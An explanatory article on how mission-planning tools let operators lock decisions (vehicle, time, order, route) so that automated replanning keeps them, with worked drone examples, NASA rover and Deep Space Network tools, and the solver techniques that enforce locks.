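# Locking parts of a mission plan: how operators' decisions stay fixed when software replans

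## Replanning and why operators want some decisions kept

A mission plan is a set of decisions about which vehicle or crew does each task, when, by what route and with what resources. Planning software can produce a plan from a description of the tasks and vehicles. If the situation, goals or resources change, the software can replan, which means computing a new plan, often in seconds. It normally changes whatever improves the result, and this can include choices a person made deliberately. Some planning tools therefore let the operator, the person responsible for the plan, lock parts of it, and the software then has to build the new plan around those parts.

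### What a plan contains

A seabed survey has most of the elements of a typical mission plan. In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues set up missions in which two to four underwater vehicles divide 10 to 32 tasks. Each task requires a camera, a sonar or a hydrogen sulfide sensor, and a vehicle may carry only some of these. The plan gives every vehicle an ordered list of tasks and a point on the surface where a ship will collect it.

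A fixed-wing drone cannot turn on the spot, so its route must be planned in more detail. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and arcs no tighter than the aircraft can fly. The length of such a path depends on the drone's heading as it reaches and leaves each target. The route and the division of tasks therefore affect each other, and the method plans both together.

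Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, describes a fuller case, the daily plan for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. Its activities overlap and vary in length. They draw on a battery and limited data storage, and they have to fit around communication windows. An ordinary photograph needs good light, whereas the infrared spectrometer has to be cold and dark. The scientists ask for more than the rover can do in a day, so planning includes deciding what to leave out.

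### How a solver chooses a plan

The solver is the program that searches for a plan. It works from constraints, which are conditions a plan must meet to be feasible, and an objective, which is the quantity to minimise or maximise. In the underwater missions of Ameri and colleagues, a plan is infeasible if it omits or repeats a task, gives a task to a vehicle without the right sensor, or ends a vehicle's route anywhere but at a surface point. Among the feasible plans, the solver looks for the one that finishes the whole mission soonest.

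A much smaller problem is enough to show what happens when a plan changes. Three drones, A, B and C, have to photograph three sites, X, Y and Z. The flight times in minutes are:

| | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Drone C | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The constraint is that each drone takes one site and each site gets one drone. The solver minimises the objective, total flight time. The best plan sends A to X, B to Y and C to Z (A-X, B-Y, C-Z for short), for a total of 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 minutes.

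This example has only six feasible plans, so a person could check them all. Ten drones and ten sites would allow 3,628,800. For this kind of one-to-one matching, solvers can use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment without listing every possibility. Problems in which each vehicle visits several sites in some order are much harder. They are related to the travelling salesman problem, for which no known method is both exact and fast on large cases, so solvers often return a good plan that may not be the best one.

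### What sets off replanning

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, give two triggers for replanning: the world turns out to differ from what the plan assumed, or the goals change. The drone method of Liu and colleagues handles both. During the flight, new tasks may appear, a drone may drop out through mechanical failure or loss of communication, leaving the others to take over its remaining tasks, or both may happen together.

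A single unexpected change may disrupt much later steps in a plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who has already checked a bag at the airport when the situation changes. The only flights now available arrive too late for the last train at the destination, so the traveller has to replan the train journey as well as the flight.

Replanning is now fast enough to do very often. The method of Liu and colleagues plans a path in about 0.0003 seconds. That path is 9.57% longer than the one from simulated annealing, a search method that takes tens of thousands of times as long. Armed forces are also trying out replanning during missions. In a demonstration on September 10, 2026, the US Navy and the drone maker General Atomics used a system that let operators define objectives, tasks, priorities and coordination rules. The company's software then adapted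 the plan in real time as a simulated scenario developed, according to a press release in Seapower Magazine, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026).

A small disturbance can lead to a very different plan. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports tests of a travel-planning system in which one attraction closed. Replanning from scratch kept 35% of the itinerary, while replanning from the old itinerary kept 81%. The closure therefore did not require most of the changes made when replanning from scratch.

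*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) defines replanning in a way that can take the old plan into account. The original problem has an initial state I and goals G. After a change, there is a new state I′ and possibly new goals G′. Replanning means finding a plan that gets from I′ to G′ while respecting a set of constraints ψ from the previous plan. If ψ is empty, the solver ignores the old plan and starts afresh. Locking part of a plan lets the operator add a constraint to ψ.

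### Hard and soft locks

Locks belong to mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both make and change decisions in a shared plan. In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) built an early example, an assistant for routing trains. They expected the human manager to set the high-level goals and the computer to keep track of details. Smith lists "locking actions down" among the edits such systems often allow, along with moving and removing actions. For example, the Mars scientists might ask the planner to keep activities A, B and C, but do A before 4 pm and B before C.

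A hard lock is an operator's decision that no new plan may change unless someone with authority removes the lock. It adds a constraint, which reduces the number of feasible plans, sometimes to none. A soft lock is an operator's decision that the solver may change at a stated penalty in the objective. Talamadupula and colleagues use such penalties for everything they carry over from the old plan, because the change in the world may have made some earlier actions or commitments impossible to keep. If all of them were compulsory, the solver might find no plan.

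Suppose the operator wants drone A at site Y, perhaps because A has the only camera that can handle the glare off the water there and nobody entered this in the model. The operator puts a hard lock on A-Y. Two feasible plans remain, and the better one is A-Y, B-X, C-Z, with a total of 6 + 5 + 6 = 17 minutes. This is two minutes more than the best plan without the lock, a difference known as the price of the lock.

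Then the wind rises, and the flight from C's position to site Z takes 12 minutes instead of 6. The totals for all six plans become:

| Plan | Total before the wind | Total after the wind |
|---|---|---|
| A-X, B-Y, C-Z | 15 | 21 |
| A-X, B-Z, C-Y | 19 | 19 |
| A-Y, B-X, C-Z (the existing plan) | 17 | 23 |
| A-Y, B-Z, C-X | 23 | 23 |
| A-Z, B-X, C-Y | 21 | 21 |
| A-Z, B-Y, C-X | 23 | 23 |

Without the lock, the solver chooses A-X, B-Z, C-Y, at 19 minutes. All three drones get a new site, although the wind affected only one flight, and site Y gets a drone whose camera cannot cope with the glare. With the lock, the best total is 23 minutes. The existing plan achieves that, so every drone can carry on as before. (A-Y, B-Z, C-X also takes 23 minutes, but it would swap the sites of B and C for no gain.)

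With a soft lock, the result would depend on the penalty. If the penalty for moving A away from Y were three minutes, the lock would hold before the wind, because 15 + 3 is more than 17, but not afterwards, because 19 + 3 is less than 23.

### Reasons for locking a decision

The drone operator's reason, that the model leaves something out, is a common one. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens discuss it in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, the proceedings edited by Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005). The model's builders may have forgotten a feature until they saw a "solution" that violated it. The modelling language may be unable to express the feature, or the feature may be so specific that covering all its variations would be impractical. Kirkpatrick and her colleagues advise letting the operator add constraints and request a revised plan.

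Operators do not always state such reasons, even to a system that could take them into account. Ferguson and colleagues recorded a conversation in which their train-routing assistant warned a manager that bad weather at Toledo would add five hours to a route. The manager said this was fine and went on to the next train. Nothing in the model accounted for that choice, and a program that minimised travel time could well have reversed it.

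Correcting the model instead of locking the plan would be sensible for the glare at site Y, since the problem will come up again. It is harder when preferences keep changing. Smith observes that the Mars scientists began without a clear idea of what was achievable or what they preferred. They developed their preferences by looking at a draft plan and picking out the parts they wanted to preserve or change. Those preferences also depended heavily on the rover's condition and the scientists' latest discoveries. A lock lets someone keep a good choice before anyone has worked out a general rule to justify it.

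Other people may also have acted on the decision. Talamadupula and colleagues distinguish several sources of such commitments. Others may have built their own plans around part of the published one, the plan may be subject to limits on cost or time, or someone may already have paid to set up part of it. If a ground team has driven to site Y with spare batteries for drone A, sending A to X wastes the team's trip, which total flight time does not measure.

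Some commitments have legal force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* sets the rules for U-space airspace, the drone zones that EU member states designate. Before each flight there, a drone operator must request an authorisation and then comply with it, within set deviation thresholds. A new route outside those thresholds would breach the authorisation, even if it saved time.

Planning programs protect some commitments without an operator's help. In Liu and colleagues' method, the next allocation leaves out any drone that is on its way to a task, and other drones cannot take that task. But this protection begins only when the program assigns the task, and a ground team may have set out hours before that.

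A further reason is the work of checking. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, argue that keeping a new plan close to the old one matters most when people have already validated the old one and the validation took considerable effort. How much work a change creates depends on how the actions hang together. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates the average number of actions that need revalidating when one action, picked at random, fails:

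1 + R(G)/n

Here n is the number of actions in the plan, and R(G) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. The average is 6.5 if 12 actions each depend on the one before, and 2.5 if the same 12 form three separate chains of four. These are worst-case figures, because a substitute with the same effect can leave the later actions valid. When the solver replaces an action by choice, the actions that depend on it also need to be checked, so locking an early action in a long chain can save a good deal of checking.

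Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the plan. Kirkpatrick and colleagues recommend close human scrutiny and a final human approval wherever the stakes are high, and *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* also rejects fully automated planning in many situations where human responsibility is paramount. Bresina, Jónsson, Morris and Rajan, in the same workshop proceedings, report that on the Mars rover missions the person who built each day's plan had to present it at an approval meeting, defend it against criticism from scientists and engineers, and sign off on its validity. Early tests showed that a plan built entirely by the software was too difficult for that person to analyse in the time available. The human planners preferred to build the plan up in small pieces that they understood. If the software later rearranges those pieces, the person who signed off has to study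 the plan again before defending it.

Faster computers weaken the argument that an old plan should be kept because making a new one takes time and effort. Tewari proves that when replanning takes no time or effort, the only reason left to keep a plan is that others depend on it, and he includes the human overseers who may have approved it. The proof therefore covers commitments, approval, and any rechecking those people must do. It does not cover operator knowledge that is missing from the model, because Tewari assumes that, apart from the disruption of changing plans, a new plan is always at least as good as a repaired one. That assumption fails in the drone example, where the 19-minute plan is better than the 23-minute one only by the solver's objective. If C's photographs of site Y are useless, A will have to fly there anyway.

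## What an operator can lock, and how planning tools offer it

The lock in the drone example fixed only the decision that drone A would photograph site Y. The solver could still change A's route and when it flew. An operator who cares about the time or the route needs a different lock, but locking more than necessary leaves the solver fewer ways to respond when something goes wrong.

### Kinds of lock within one plan

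A lock can cover anything from one property of one task to the whole plan.

| What the lock fixes | Example | What the solver may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion or exclusion | Photograph site Y today, leave out site X | The drone, time and route for Y |
| Exact time | Start photographing Y at 10:15 | The drone and its route |
| Time window | Photograph Y between 10:00 and 10:30 | The drone, its route and the exact start |
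| Vehicle | Use drone A at Y | The time and route |
| Order | Photograph Y after the ground team has laid out a marker | The drone, its route and both times |
| Route | Approach Y along the river | The time, and sometimes the drone |
| A period | Keep everything planned from 10:00 to 11:00 | Everything outside that hour |
| A set of tasks | Keep the tasks at X and Y as they are | The task at Z |
| The whole plan | Keep the approved plan | Nothing |

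A lock on a single task narrows a choice that the solver would otherwise make freely. In *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2*, Tate describes the general form, in which the user selects an open choice and restricts it to one or some of its possible values. An exact time is the narrowest possible time window. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) use the word "pin" for restricting a task to an exact time in the tools for NASA's Perseverance rover.

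A time window can have a limit at only one end. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to finish a drive before 13:30, whenever it starts. A limit can also be set relative to an event instead of a clock time. A window that closes one hour before sunset moves with the seasons, so nobody has to update it.

Route locks tend to restrict more than they appear to. A route drawn for one fixed-wing drone may be impossible for another with a larger turning circle. Locking one leg also fixes the drone's heading at both ends, which can lengthen the neighbouring legs even though they are unlocked.

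A lock on a time period and a lock on a set of tasks can cover the same activities at first but different ones later. If the operator locks the hour from 10:00 to 11:00, the tool needs a rule for a task that runs from 10:50 to 11:20, and another for a new task that would fit into a gap within the hour. If the operator left the gap on purpose, to give a battery time to recharge, the lock on the hour should keep new tasks out. A lock on the tasks alone would let the solver fill the gap.

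A lock on the whole plan may be meant to stop changes by people as much as by the solver. In *COCPIT*, Deliz, Connell and colleagues describe the tool that scientists and engineers use to build Perseverance's plans. Many of them edit the same plan at once during the first half of a planning shift. When they finish, a user with broad permissions can lock the plan so that nobody changes it by accident after the final review.

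### Exact times and orderings after a delay

A lock on a task's time and a lock on its order can give the same plan as long as everything runs on schedule. Suppose the ground team at site Y has to lay out a marker that gives the photographs a scale. The team expects to finish at 10:15. Drone A starts photographing at that moment and needs five minutes. If the team is late, A's start time depends on which lock the operator chose:

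| Lock on A's photographs | Team finishes at 10:15 | Team finishes at 10:22 | Team finishes at 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact time: start at 10:15 | 10:15 | 10:15, without the marker | 10:15, without the marker |
| Order only: after the marker | 10:15 | 10:22 | 10:30 |
| Order, and a window from 10:00 to 10:30 | 10:15 | 10:22 | No feasible time |
| Order, and exact time | 10:15 | No feasible time | No feasible time |

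The exact-time lock holds in every case, but after a delay the photographs have no scale. The solver cannot detect this problem because nothing in its model connects the photographs to the marker. The order-only lock keeps that connection, but A's start may slip too far. If A's permission to fly over the site expires at 10:30 and the model omits this limit, the solver could produce a plan that satisfies the lock but is illegal. Adding the permission window to the model prevents this. If the operator locks both the order and the exact time, even a short delay leaves no feasible plan, which is the right result only if the operator needs both.

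The reason for the lock should therefore determine whether it fixes a time or an order. A task tied to a satellite pass or a booked airspace slot needs a fixed time, whereas a task that uses the result of another needs a fixed order. An operator who drags a task to 10:15 on a timeline might mean either, and a tool that stores only "10:15" does not record which.

### What to record with a lock

A bare mark on a task is enough for the solver. The people who later have to decide whether to keep the lock need more. A useful record for the lock on drone A might look like this:

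| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Drone A photographs site Y. The time and route remain free. |
| Owner | Planner on the morning shift |
| Reason | Only A's camera can handle the glare off the water |
| Expiry | 16:00, when the glare is gone |
| Who may release it | The planner on duty or the mission commander |

Recording exactly what is locked keeps a later reader from assuming that the time is fixed too. Recording the reason lets someone else judge whether the lock is still necessary. For example, if a technician fits a filter to drone B's camera at noon, the afternoon planner can release the lock without finding the person who set it. Who may release the lock needs its own entry because the owner may be off shift when someone has to decide whether to release it.

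Some planning systems keep parts of such a record. Tate points out that recording who is responsible for each change to a plan, and what depends on it, makes it easier to change the plan later and to relax constraints. Some planners built at the University of Edinburgh recorded this information. A typical request for time on NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, includes a comment explaining its purpose (Johnston, Mason and colleagues, 2025, *Automating the Request Process for the Deep Space Network*).

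The Perseverance tool restricts what each role may edit, but users choose their own role from a menu. Many team members divide their time between several roles, so the enforcement is what Deliz and colleagues call "honor-based". This suits a team whose members trust one another. It prevents some accidental edits but would not stop someone who chose the wrong role in order to release a lock.

Expiry dates matter most where people reuse parts of plans. A rover plan covers one or a few Martian days, so most locks in it soon lose their effect. But the Perseverance team also keeps a library of reusable activities, and a time constraint stored with an activity is included by default whenever someone adds that activity to a plan. Unless someone edits it, the constraint can outlast the reason for it.

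### MAPGEN, the planner for Spirit and Opportunity

Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and each rover needed a new plan every Martian day. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the team on the ground had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose scientific goals, build a plan and turn it into commands. The operator who built the plan, known as the Tactical Activity Planner, used a program called MAPGEN.

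MAPGEN combined two existing pieces of software. APGEN, an editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), displayed activities on a timeline and could point out broken rules but not help fix them. EUROPA, from NASA's Ames Research Center, could reason about constraints and search for plans. APGEN had no convenient way to enter a constraint between two activities, so the developers added a separate tool, the Constraint Editor.

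The scientists' "daily constraints" were entered through this editor. They specified what an observation needed in order to be useful, for example that three images of the atmosphere be taken at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. These were hard constraints, and MAPGEN enforced them continuously. Scientists could not express preferences this way. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as close to noon as possible.

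Other constraints came from the solver's own choices. A flight rule might forbid moving the rover's arm while the rover was driving. Either activity could go first, so the solver picked an order and stored it as what Bresina and colleagues call an "expedient" constraint. In the finished schedule, a drive before an arm movement looks the same whether a scientist required that order or the solver chose it arbitrarily. Software has to store the two kinds of constraint separately, as MAPGEN did, to keep people's decisions fixed while remaining free to revise its own.

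#### Moving an activity by hand

EUROPA kept a range of permissible times for each activity as well as the time displayed, and calculated that range by time propagation (covered in the next section). When an operator dragged an activity along the timeline in a constrained move, MAPGEN stopped it at the ends of its range. Once the operator let go, MAPGEN adjusted any dependent activities to give a valid plan.

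Suppose a drive runs from 10:00 to 11:00, and an arm movement follows from 11:00 to 11:30 and must finish by noon. If the operator drags the drive 20 minutes later, the arm movement also moves 20 minutes later. The drive cannot start after 10:30, because the arm movement would then finish after noon. A constrained move kept the expedient order, so it could shift the arm movement but not place it before the drive.

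To swap the two, the operator used a super-move, which temporarily relaxed the expedient constraints but kept the scientists' constraints in force. Bresina and colleagues describe it as a small replanning operation. MAPGEN took the dragged activity and everything that belonged to it out of the plan, then looked for a valid position as close as possible to where the operator dropped it. If it found none, it kept the plan as it was before the move.

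#### From "plan all" to placing one activity

Operators could also choose how much of the plan to hand over to the solver. Activities that were not yet in the plan waited in a list called the hopper, and MAPGEN offered three ways of bringing them in:

- "Plan all" left everything to the solver, which tried to fit in as much science as possible.
- "Plan selected goals" inserted the observations that the operator had picked into the existing partial plan.
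- "Place selected goals" took a single activity and an approximate time, and the solver searched for a valid position close to that time.

These controls did not guarantee that an activity would get into the plan. To return an answer quickly, the solver stopped trying to place an activity once the effort exceeded an allowance that depended on the activity's priority. The time an operator chose under "place selected goals" only guided the search.

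According to Bresina and colleagues, "Plan all" produced plans that were close to the best possible by the solver's measure, the number of observations they contained, but operators rarely used it. The plans tended to have no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the daily approval meeting. They also often did poorly on preferences that nobody had entered in the model. Some of these would have been difficult to enter, such as an acceptable pattern of power use over the day, or how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands.

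Operators often used "plan selected goals" instead of "plan all". Repeating it led to a similar plan, but they could understand and adjust each addition as they made it. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any time. This comes from the developers' observations of the mission, not from a controlled comparison. If the finished plans were similar, the main benefit of the slower method was that operators knew how the plan was built.

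#### The reference schedule

Building a plan in small steps only works if each step leaves the earlier ones largely alone. MAPGEN achieved this with a reference schedule, a list of preferred times for the activities. Whenever the operator asked for a change, the program searched for a new plan whose times were as close as possible to the reference, then updated the reference to match the new plan. If someone moved a photograph to 11:20, the program would try to keep it at 11:20 during later changes.

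The reference schedule also influenced the solver's expedient choices. When two activities could not overlap, the solver favored the order that kept both close to their reference times. The reference schedule did not have to be feasible. An operator could roughly arrange activities in the hopper, with conflicts between them, and then have MAPGEN produce a valid plan similar to that arrangement.

This resembles a soft lock on every activity, but it gave operators much less control than individual locks would have. A placement lasted only as long as it violated no constraint. If a new observation came with its own constraints, the photograph at 11:20 might have to move, and the operator could not directly tell the solver to move something else.

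MAPGEN's users told its developers that they wanted to limit what the software could change when it enforced constraints and rules. In particular, they wanted to keep a stretch of time in the plan or a chosen set of activities unchanged, which MAPGEN did not offer. An operator could have come close by giving each activity a narrow time window in the Constraint Editor. But Bresina and colleagues say that tightening and loosening hard constraints to express preferences was already too slow and too primitive, and locking a whole morning that way would have required even more of this work.

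Users also wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. EUROPA could not propagate information through an inconsistent plan, so MAPGEN always kept the underlying plan consistent. The developers designed a way to switch individual constraints off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

### Steering by agenda, sketch and advice

Tate's O-Plan, developed at the University of Edinburgh, treats a plan as a set of constraints that the user and the software add to or relax together. An agenda lists what remains to be decided. Either side can work on an item, or leave it for the other by adding a suitable entry. A separate part of the program checks each change for consistency but never makes decisions of its own, which makes it easier to keep track of who changed what.

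In Tate's design for the user's side, a user restricts choices in a temporary "what if" layer and can abandon a series of decisions that turns out badly. O-Plan keeps the excluded values as a separate alternative so that the search does not lose possible plans. For example, if the operator restricts site Y to drone A, O-Plan keeps a branch in which drone B or C goes there. So the restriction is weaker than a hard lock, unless the solver needs permission to return to that branch.

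O-Plan also connects such decisions with authority. Tate argues that users should give permission explicitly, for a named phase of a named plan option and to a stated level of detail. A commander could then authorise software to plan a deployment but not to carry it out. O-Plan supported only a simple version of this at the time, but it addressed who may change or release a decision, which MAPGEN's controls left to the people in the room.

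PASSAT, from the research institute SRI International, was designed with special operations missions in mind. The user starts with an outline like one they might write on a whiteboard, which Myers, Jarvis and colleagues call a sketch in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*. The sketch contains some of the tasks, perhaps with details missing, and can mix broad goals with specific steps. PASSAT generates complete plans that contain the sketch, and the user chooses among them. If the sketch cannot lead to a valid plan under the program's standard procedures, PASSAT identifies the problems and suggests repairs, but the user decides which to make.

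A sketch works much like a set of inclusion locks. PASSAT's advice is broader, because it applies to tasks that are not yet in the plan. Myers and colleagues give the examples "Don't use more than 3 landing zones" and a requirement that every landing zone be less than a mile from the hostage site. Locking three particular landing zones would not stop the solver from adding a fourth, but the advice covers any that it might add. PASSAT allows a step to violate advice if necessary, but it notifies the user and adds an item to the agenda.

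PASSAT also lets users tell the software to ignore a constraint, which MAPGEN did not. Users may have more recent information than the program, know that a rule is too strict for the situation, or want to explore a possibility. They can also drop tasks or choose a value that the constraints rule out. This is useful when the model is incomplete, because the operator can keep a deliberate decision that conflicts with it. Ignoring constraints would be riskier with a rover's flight rules, which exist to prevent damage to a machine that nobody can repair.

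### Locks in later NASA tools

The first response to MAPGEN's problems gave operators more control without adding a lock. Human-computer interaction researchers studied the rover operations for 90 days, and their findings influenced Ensemble, a set of planning tools for later Mars missions. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that users found it disconcerting when activities jumped around for no apparent reason, even if the change corrected a violation. Ensemble therefore gave users almost complete control over where activities went. The solver listed violations and tried to explain them, but it changed the plan only when a user asked.

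When a user selected "Fix Violations", the solver moved activities or even removed some from the plan. Ensemble marked each moved activity, displayed the change and let the user undo it. This protects users from changes they did not request, but after requesting a fix, they have to check the results for changes to anything they wanted to keep. A lock would let them rule out those changes beforehand.

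#### Playbook

Playbook, another NASA scheduling tool, lets astronauts adjust their own schedules. *Increasing Crew Autonomy for Long Duration Exploration Missions* reports on crews in simulated missions on Earth, who could add activities and reschedule or reassign those classed as flexible. This division between fixed and flexible activities restricts the crew's edits, whereas MAPGEN's users had wanted limits on the software. Playbook also shows the crew when a change violates a constraint.

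By the time Zheng (2023) reviewed the work, one astronaut had used Playbook for self-scheduling aboard the International Space Station. The trial showed that self-scheduling was possible in real spaceflight, but Playbook's scheduling features were not sufficient for the station's complex constraints. A simple split between fixed and flexible activities may suit a small simulated mission better than a schedule with many interdependent activities.

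#### The Deep Space Network

The scheduling engine for the Deep Space Network had separate locks for the start of a communication session, its duration and the antenna assigned to it, according to NASA Tech Briefs in 2008. A mission could lock an antenna that suited its spacecraft and leave the time unlocked.

*Request-Driven Scheduling for NASA's Deep Space Network* (Johnston, Tran and colleagues, 2009) explains how locking fitted into the engine's design. Users entered requests, such as a certain amount of antenna time each week, and the engine turned them into sessions. Users could lock either a request or an individual session so that the engine would not alter it. Without a lock, a session that someone had moved by hand could lose its place on the next run, because the layout algorithm begins by removing a request's existing sessions and then searches for new ones.

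A broader design rule was "no unexpected schedule changes", meaning that users had to request every change, directly or by implication. The algorithms also contained no random element, so the same operations on the same data always gave the same schedule. An operator could therefore repeat a run with one added lock and see the effect of that lock alone. By February 2009, every member of a JPL team that scheduled 20 missions was using the engine in a trial.

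JPL lists the scheduling software that grew out of this work as in active use. It has handled mid-range schedules since 2011 and real-time changes since 2017. Much of the protection for an existing session now comes from the mission that holds it, which can in effect refuse to release it. Johnston, Mason and colleagues report that a mission that wants to change the draft schedule has to submit a proposal, and every affected mission must approve it or make a counterproposal.

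This protection slows the negotiations. Only one proposal can be active for a given week, so one absent scheduler can hold up every other change to that week. Schedulers typically follow about 18 weeks at once. JPL has developed an assistant called DIVA that watches for proposals and alerts the people concerned. Its developers are also working on automatic replies to routine proposals, such as small changes in setup time, under rules that each user defines. A mission could then agree to minor changes in advance and leave important decisions to a person.

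#### Perseverance

After Perseverance landed in February 2021, its operators at first locked each high-level block of activities to an exact time on Mars. Deliz and colleagues call this "pin-all" planning. A solver called Copilot then checked those times and added what the rover needed around them, such as instrument heating and computer sleep periods. If a locked time broke a rule, Copilot did not schedule that block.

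The same tool supports time windows and dependencies, which operators can mix with exact times in one plan. Images of the rover's new surroundings, for instance, might have to be taken after a drive succeeds, finished at least an hour before sunset, and ready for a particular radio pass to Earth. Operators can add a preferred start time within the window, though the solver may not be able to meet it. MAPGEN's scientists could not enter this kind of preference.

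Exact times became more of a handicap when the rover gained the ability to reschedule its own activities. The onboard system that does this, Simple Planner, first ran on October 5, 2023, and has been the primary way of operating the rover since that month. Connell and colleagues compare the old and new methods on a sample day. Under the old method, observations with the remote instruments began at 11:54:30, the drive at 13:12:34 and the images after the drive at 15:19:50. In the newer version, the observations take about 53 minutes within a two-hour window, the drive has to follow them, and the images have to follow the drive. If the observations end early, the rover can set off early instead of waiting until 13:12:34.

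Operators on Earth do not see the onboard schedule before the rover carries it out and cannot step in when the rover changes something, so they have to decide which times and orderings matter before they send the plan. They can still give an activity an exact time, and the team kept all the functions of the old method for special cases. For the first plans with Simple Planner, the ground software automatically added constraints to preserve the order of activities, reduce how many ran in parallel and limit how far each could shift. This took more development work, but Connell and colleagues considered it worthwhile for building trust. They found that earning trust and getting agreement on the new process were often harder than developing the software.

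## How a planning program is made to respect a lock

Locking a task in a planning tool has no effect until the program turns the lock into a constraint on its search. The form of the constraint depends on how the program searches for plans. A solver that chooses values for variables can drop the values that the operator has ruled out. One that improves an existing plan step by step can reject any step that would change a locked task. Locked times need a separate calculation, because fixing the time of one task limits when others can happen. Programs use logical conditions for requirements on the whole plan, such as never flying over a village.

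### Restricting the values of a variable

In the three-drone problem, drone A's site is a variable with three possible values, X, Y and Z. Locking A to site Y leaves only Y, and the solver then works as usual on a smaller problem.

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) added locks of this kind, which they call manual allocations, to the max-sum algorithm. They illustrate this with the same change as in the drone example, where A is moved to Y and the other two sites are left for B and C. Max-sum by itself has no explicit way to accept such a partial change.

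Max-sum uses a graph with a node for every drone and every task, and an edge wherever a drone could do a task. Scores pass along the edges as messages. The message from task j to drone i gives a score for each of the drone's options xᵢ:

r(xᵢ) = max { Uⱼ + Σ q(xₖ) }

Uⱼ is the task's own score, which depends on travel time, priority and how well the drones suit the task. The sum covers the other drones connected to the task, and the maximum covers everything those drones might do. The message in the other direction, from drone i to task j, adds up what the drone has heard from its other tasks:

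q(xᵢ) = α + Σ r(xᵢ)

The constant α makes the values of q add up to zero. After enough rounds, each drone adds up the messages from all its tasks and takes the option with the highest total.

A lock changes only the set of options open to the drone, Dᵢ. Locking drone i to task j sets Dᵢ = {j}, which deletes the edges between that drone and every other task. Suppose a site's score is minus the flight time if exactly one drone goes there, and a huge negative number otherwise. With A locked to Y, drone B receives these messages in the first round:

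| Message from | If B takes X | If B takes Z |
|---|---|---|
| Site X | −5 (B flies there) | −9 (C has to go) |
| Site Y | −6 (A flies there) | −6 (A flies there) |
| Site Z | −6 (C has to go) | −8 (B flies there) |
| Total | −17 | −23 |

B cannot take Y because A is already going there, so B takes X. The same calculation for C gives Z. The totals match the times of the two feasible plans with A at Y, which are 17 and 23 minutes. The lock also reduces the number of cases to check when calculating the message from site X to B, from nine combinations of what A and C might do to C's three options.

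Max-sum finds the best allocation when the graph has no loops, but the drone graph has loops because B and C both connect to X and Z. On such graphs the algorithm usually gives a good approximation, and here its answer is exact. But after the wind rises, B's two totals are both −23, and so are C's. Each drone picks its own option, so without a shared rule for breaking ties, B and C could both choose site X.

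The lock stays in place if another drone drops out. Max-sum deletes the lost drone's node, and the remaining nodes exchange messages until they converge on a new allocation, with A still limited to Y. But if A itself drops out, its lock is lost too, and site Y may go to a drone whose camera cannot handle the glare. Ramchurn and colleagues had operators check the new plan after every drop-out, change it if necessary and put it into effect themselves, which gives operators a chance to catch such an assignment.

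A drone with only one option will also take it, however low the score is. If A no longer has the fuel to reach Y, the score for Y may be very low, but A will still choose Y because it has no other option. The program needs a separate check that the locked task is still possible.

The same lock is easy to write in integer programming, where the solver looks for whole-number values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. Let x(A,Y) be 1 if drone A takes site Y and 0 if it does not, with a similar variable for each of the other eight pairs. The solver minimises the sum of each flight time multiplied by its variable. Every drone's variables must add up to 1, and so must every site's. The operator's lock is one more equation:

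x(A,Y) = 1

Setting x(A,Y) = 1 forces four other variables to 0, those for A at sites X and Z and those for B and C at site Y, which leaves four undecided. If the operator would accept either A or B at site Y, the equation x(C,Y) = 0 is enough. For a soft lock with a three-minute penalty, the solver instead adds 3 × (1 − x(A,Y)) to the objective. If a hard lock sends A to Y but A cannot reach it, an integer program that includes a fuel limit would report that no feasible plan exists, unlike max-sum.

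Neither method can lock a decision that the model has no variable for. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants a drone to approach a task from the south so that it films important ground on the way. If the model only represents which drone does which task, the operator has to choose a drone that is already in the south. If that drone later moves north, it will still be locked to the task but will no longer approach from the south.

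### Propagating times through a network

Planners such as MAPGEN handle time with a simple temporal network, because removing values one at a time is clumsy when a task can start at any of thousands of moments and each choice affects other tasks. The network has a variable for the start and end of every task, and each constraint limits the difference between two of these times or between one of them and a fixed reference time.

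Suppose task P lasts 20 minutes and can start no earlier than 10:00. Task Q lasts 15 minutes, must start at least 30 minutes after P ends, and must end by 12:00. The program first works forwards to find the earliest times. P can end at 10:20, so Q can start at 10:50. The program then works backwards from 12:00 to find the latest times. Q must start by 11:45, so P must end by 11:15 and start by 10:55.

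A lock on a start time is one more constraint, and the program repeats the calculation with it:

| Lock | P may start | Q may start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10:00 to 10:55 | 10:50 to 11:45 |
| P at 10:40 | 10:40 | 11:30 to 11:45 |
| P between 10:30 and 10:45 | 10:30 to 10:45 | 11:20 to 11:45 |
| Q at 11:00 | 10:00 to 10:10 | 11:00 |
| P at 11:00 | No feasible time | No feasible time |

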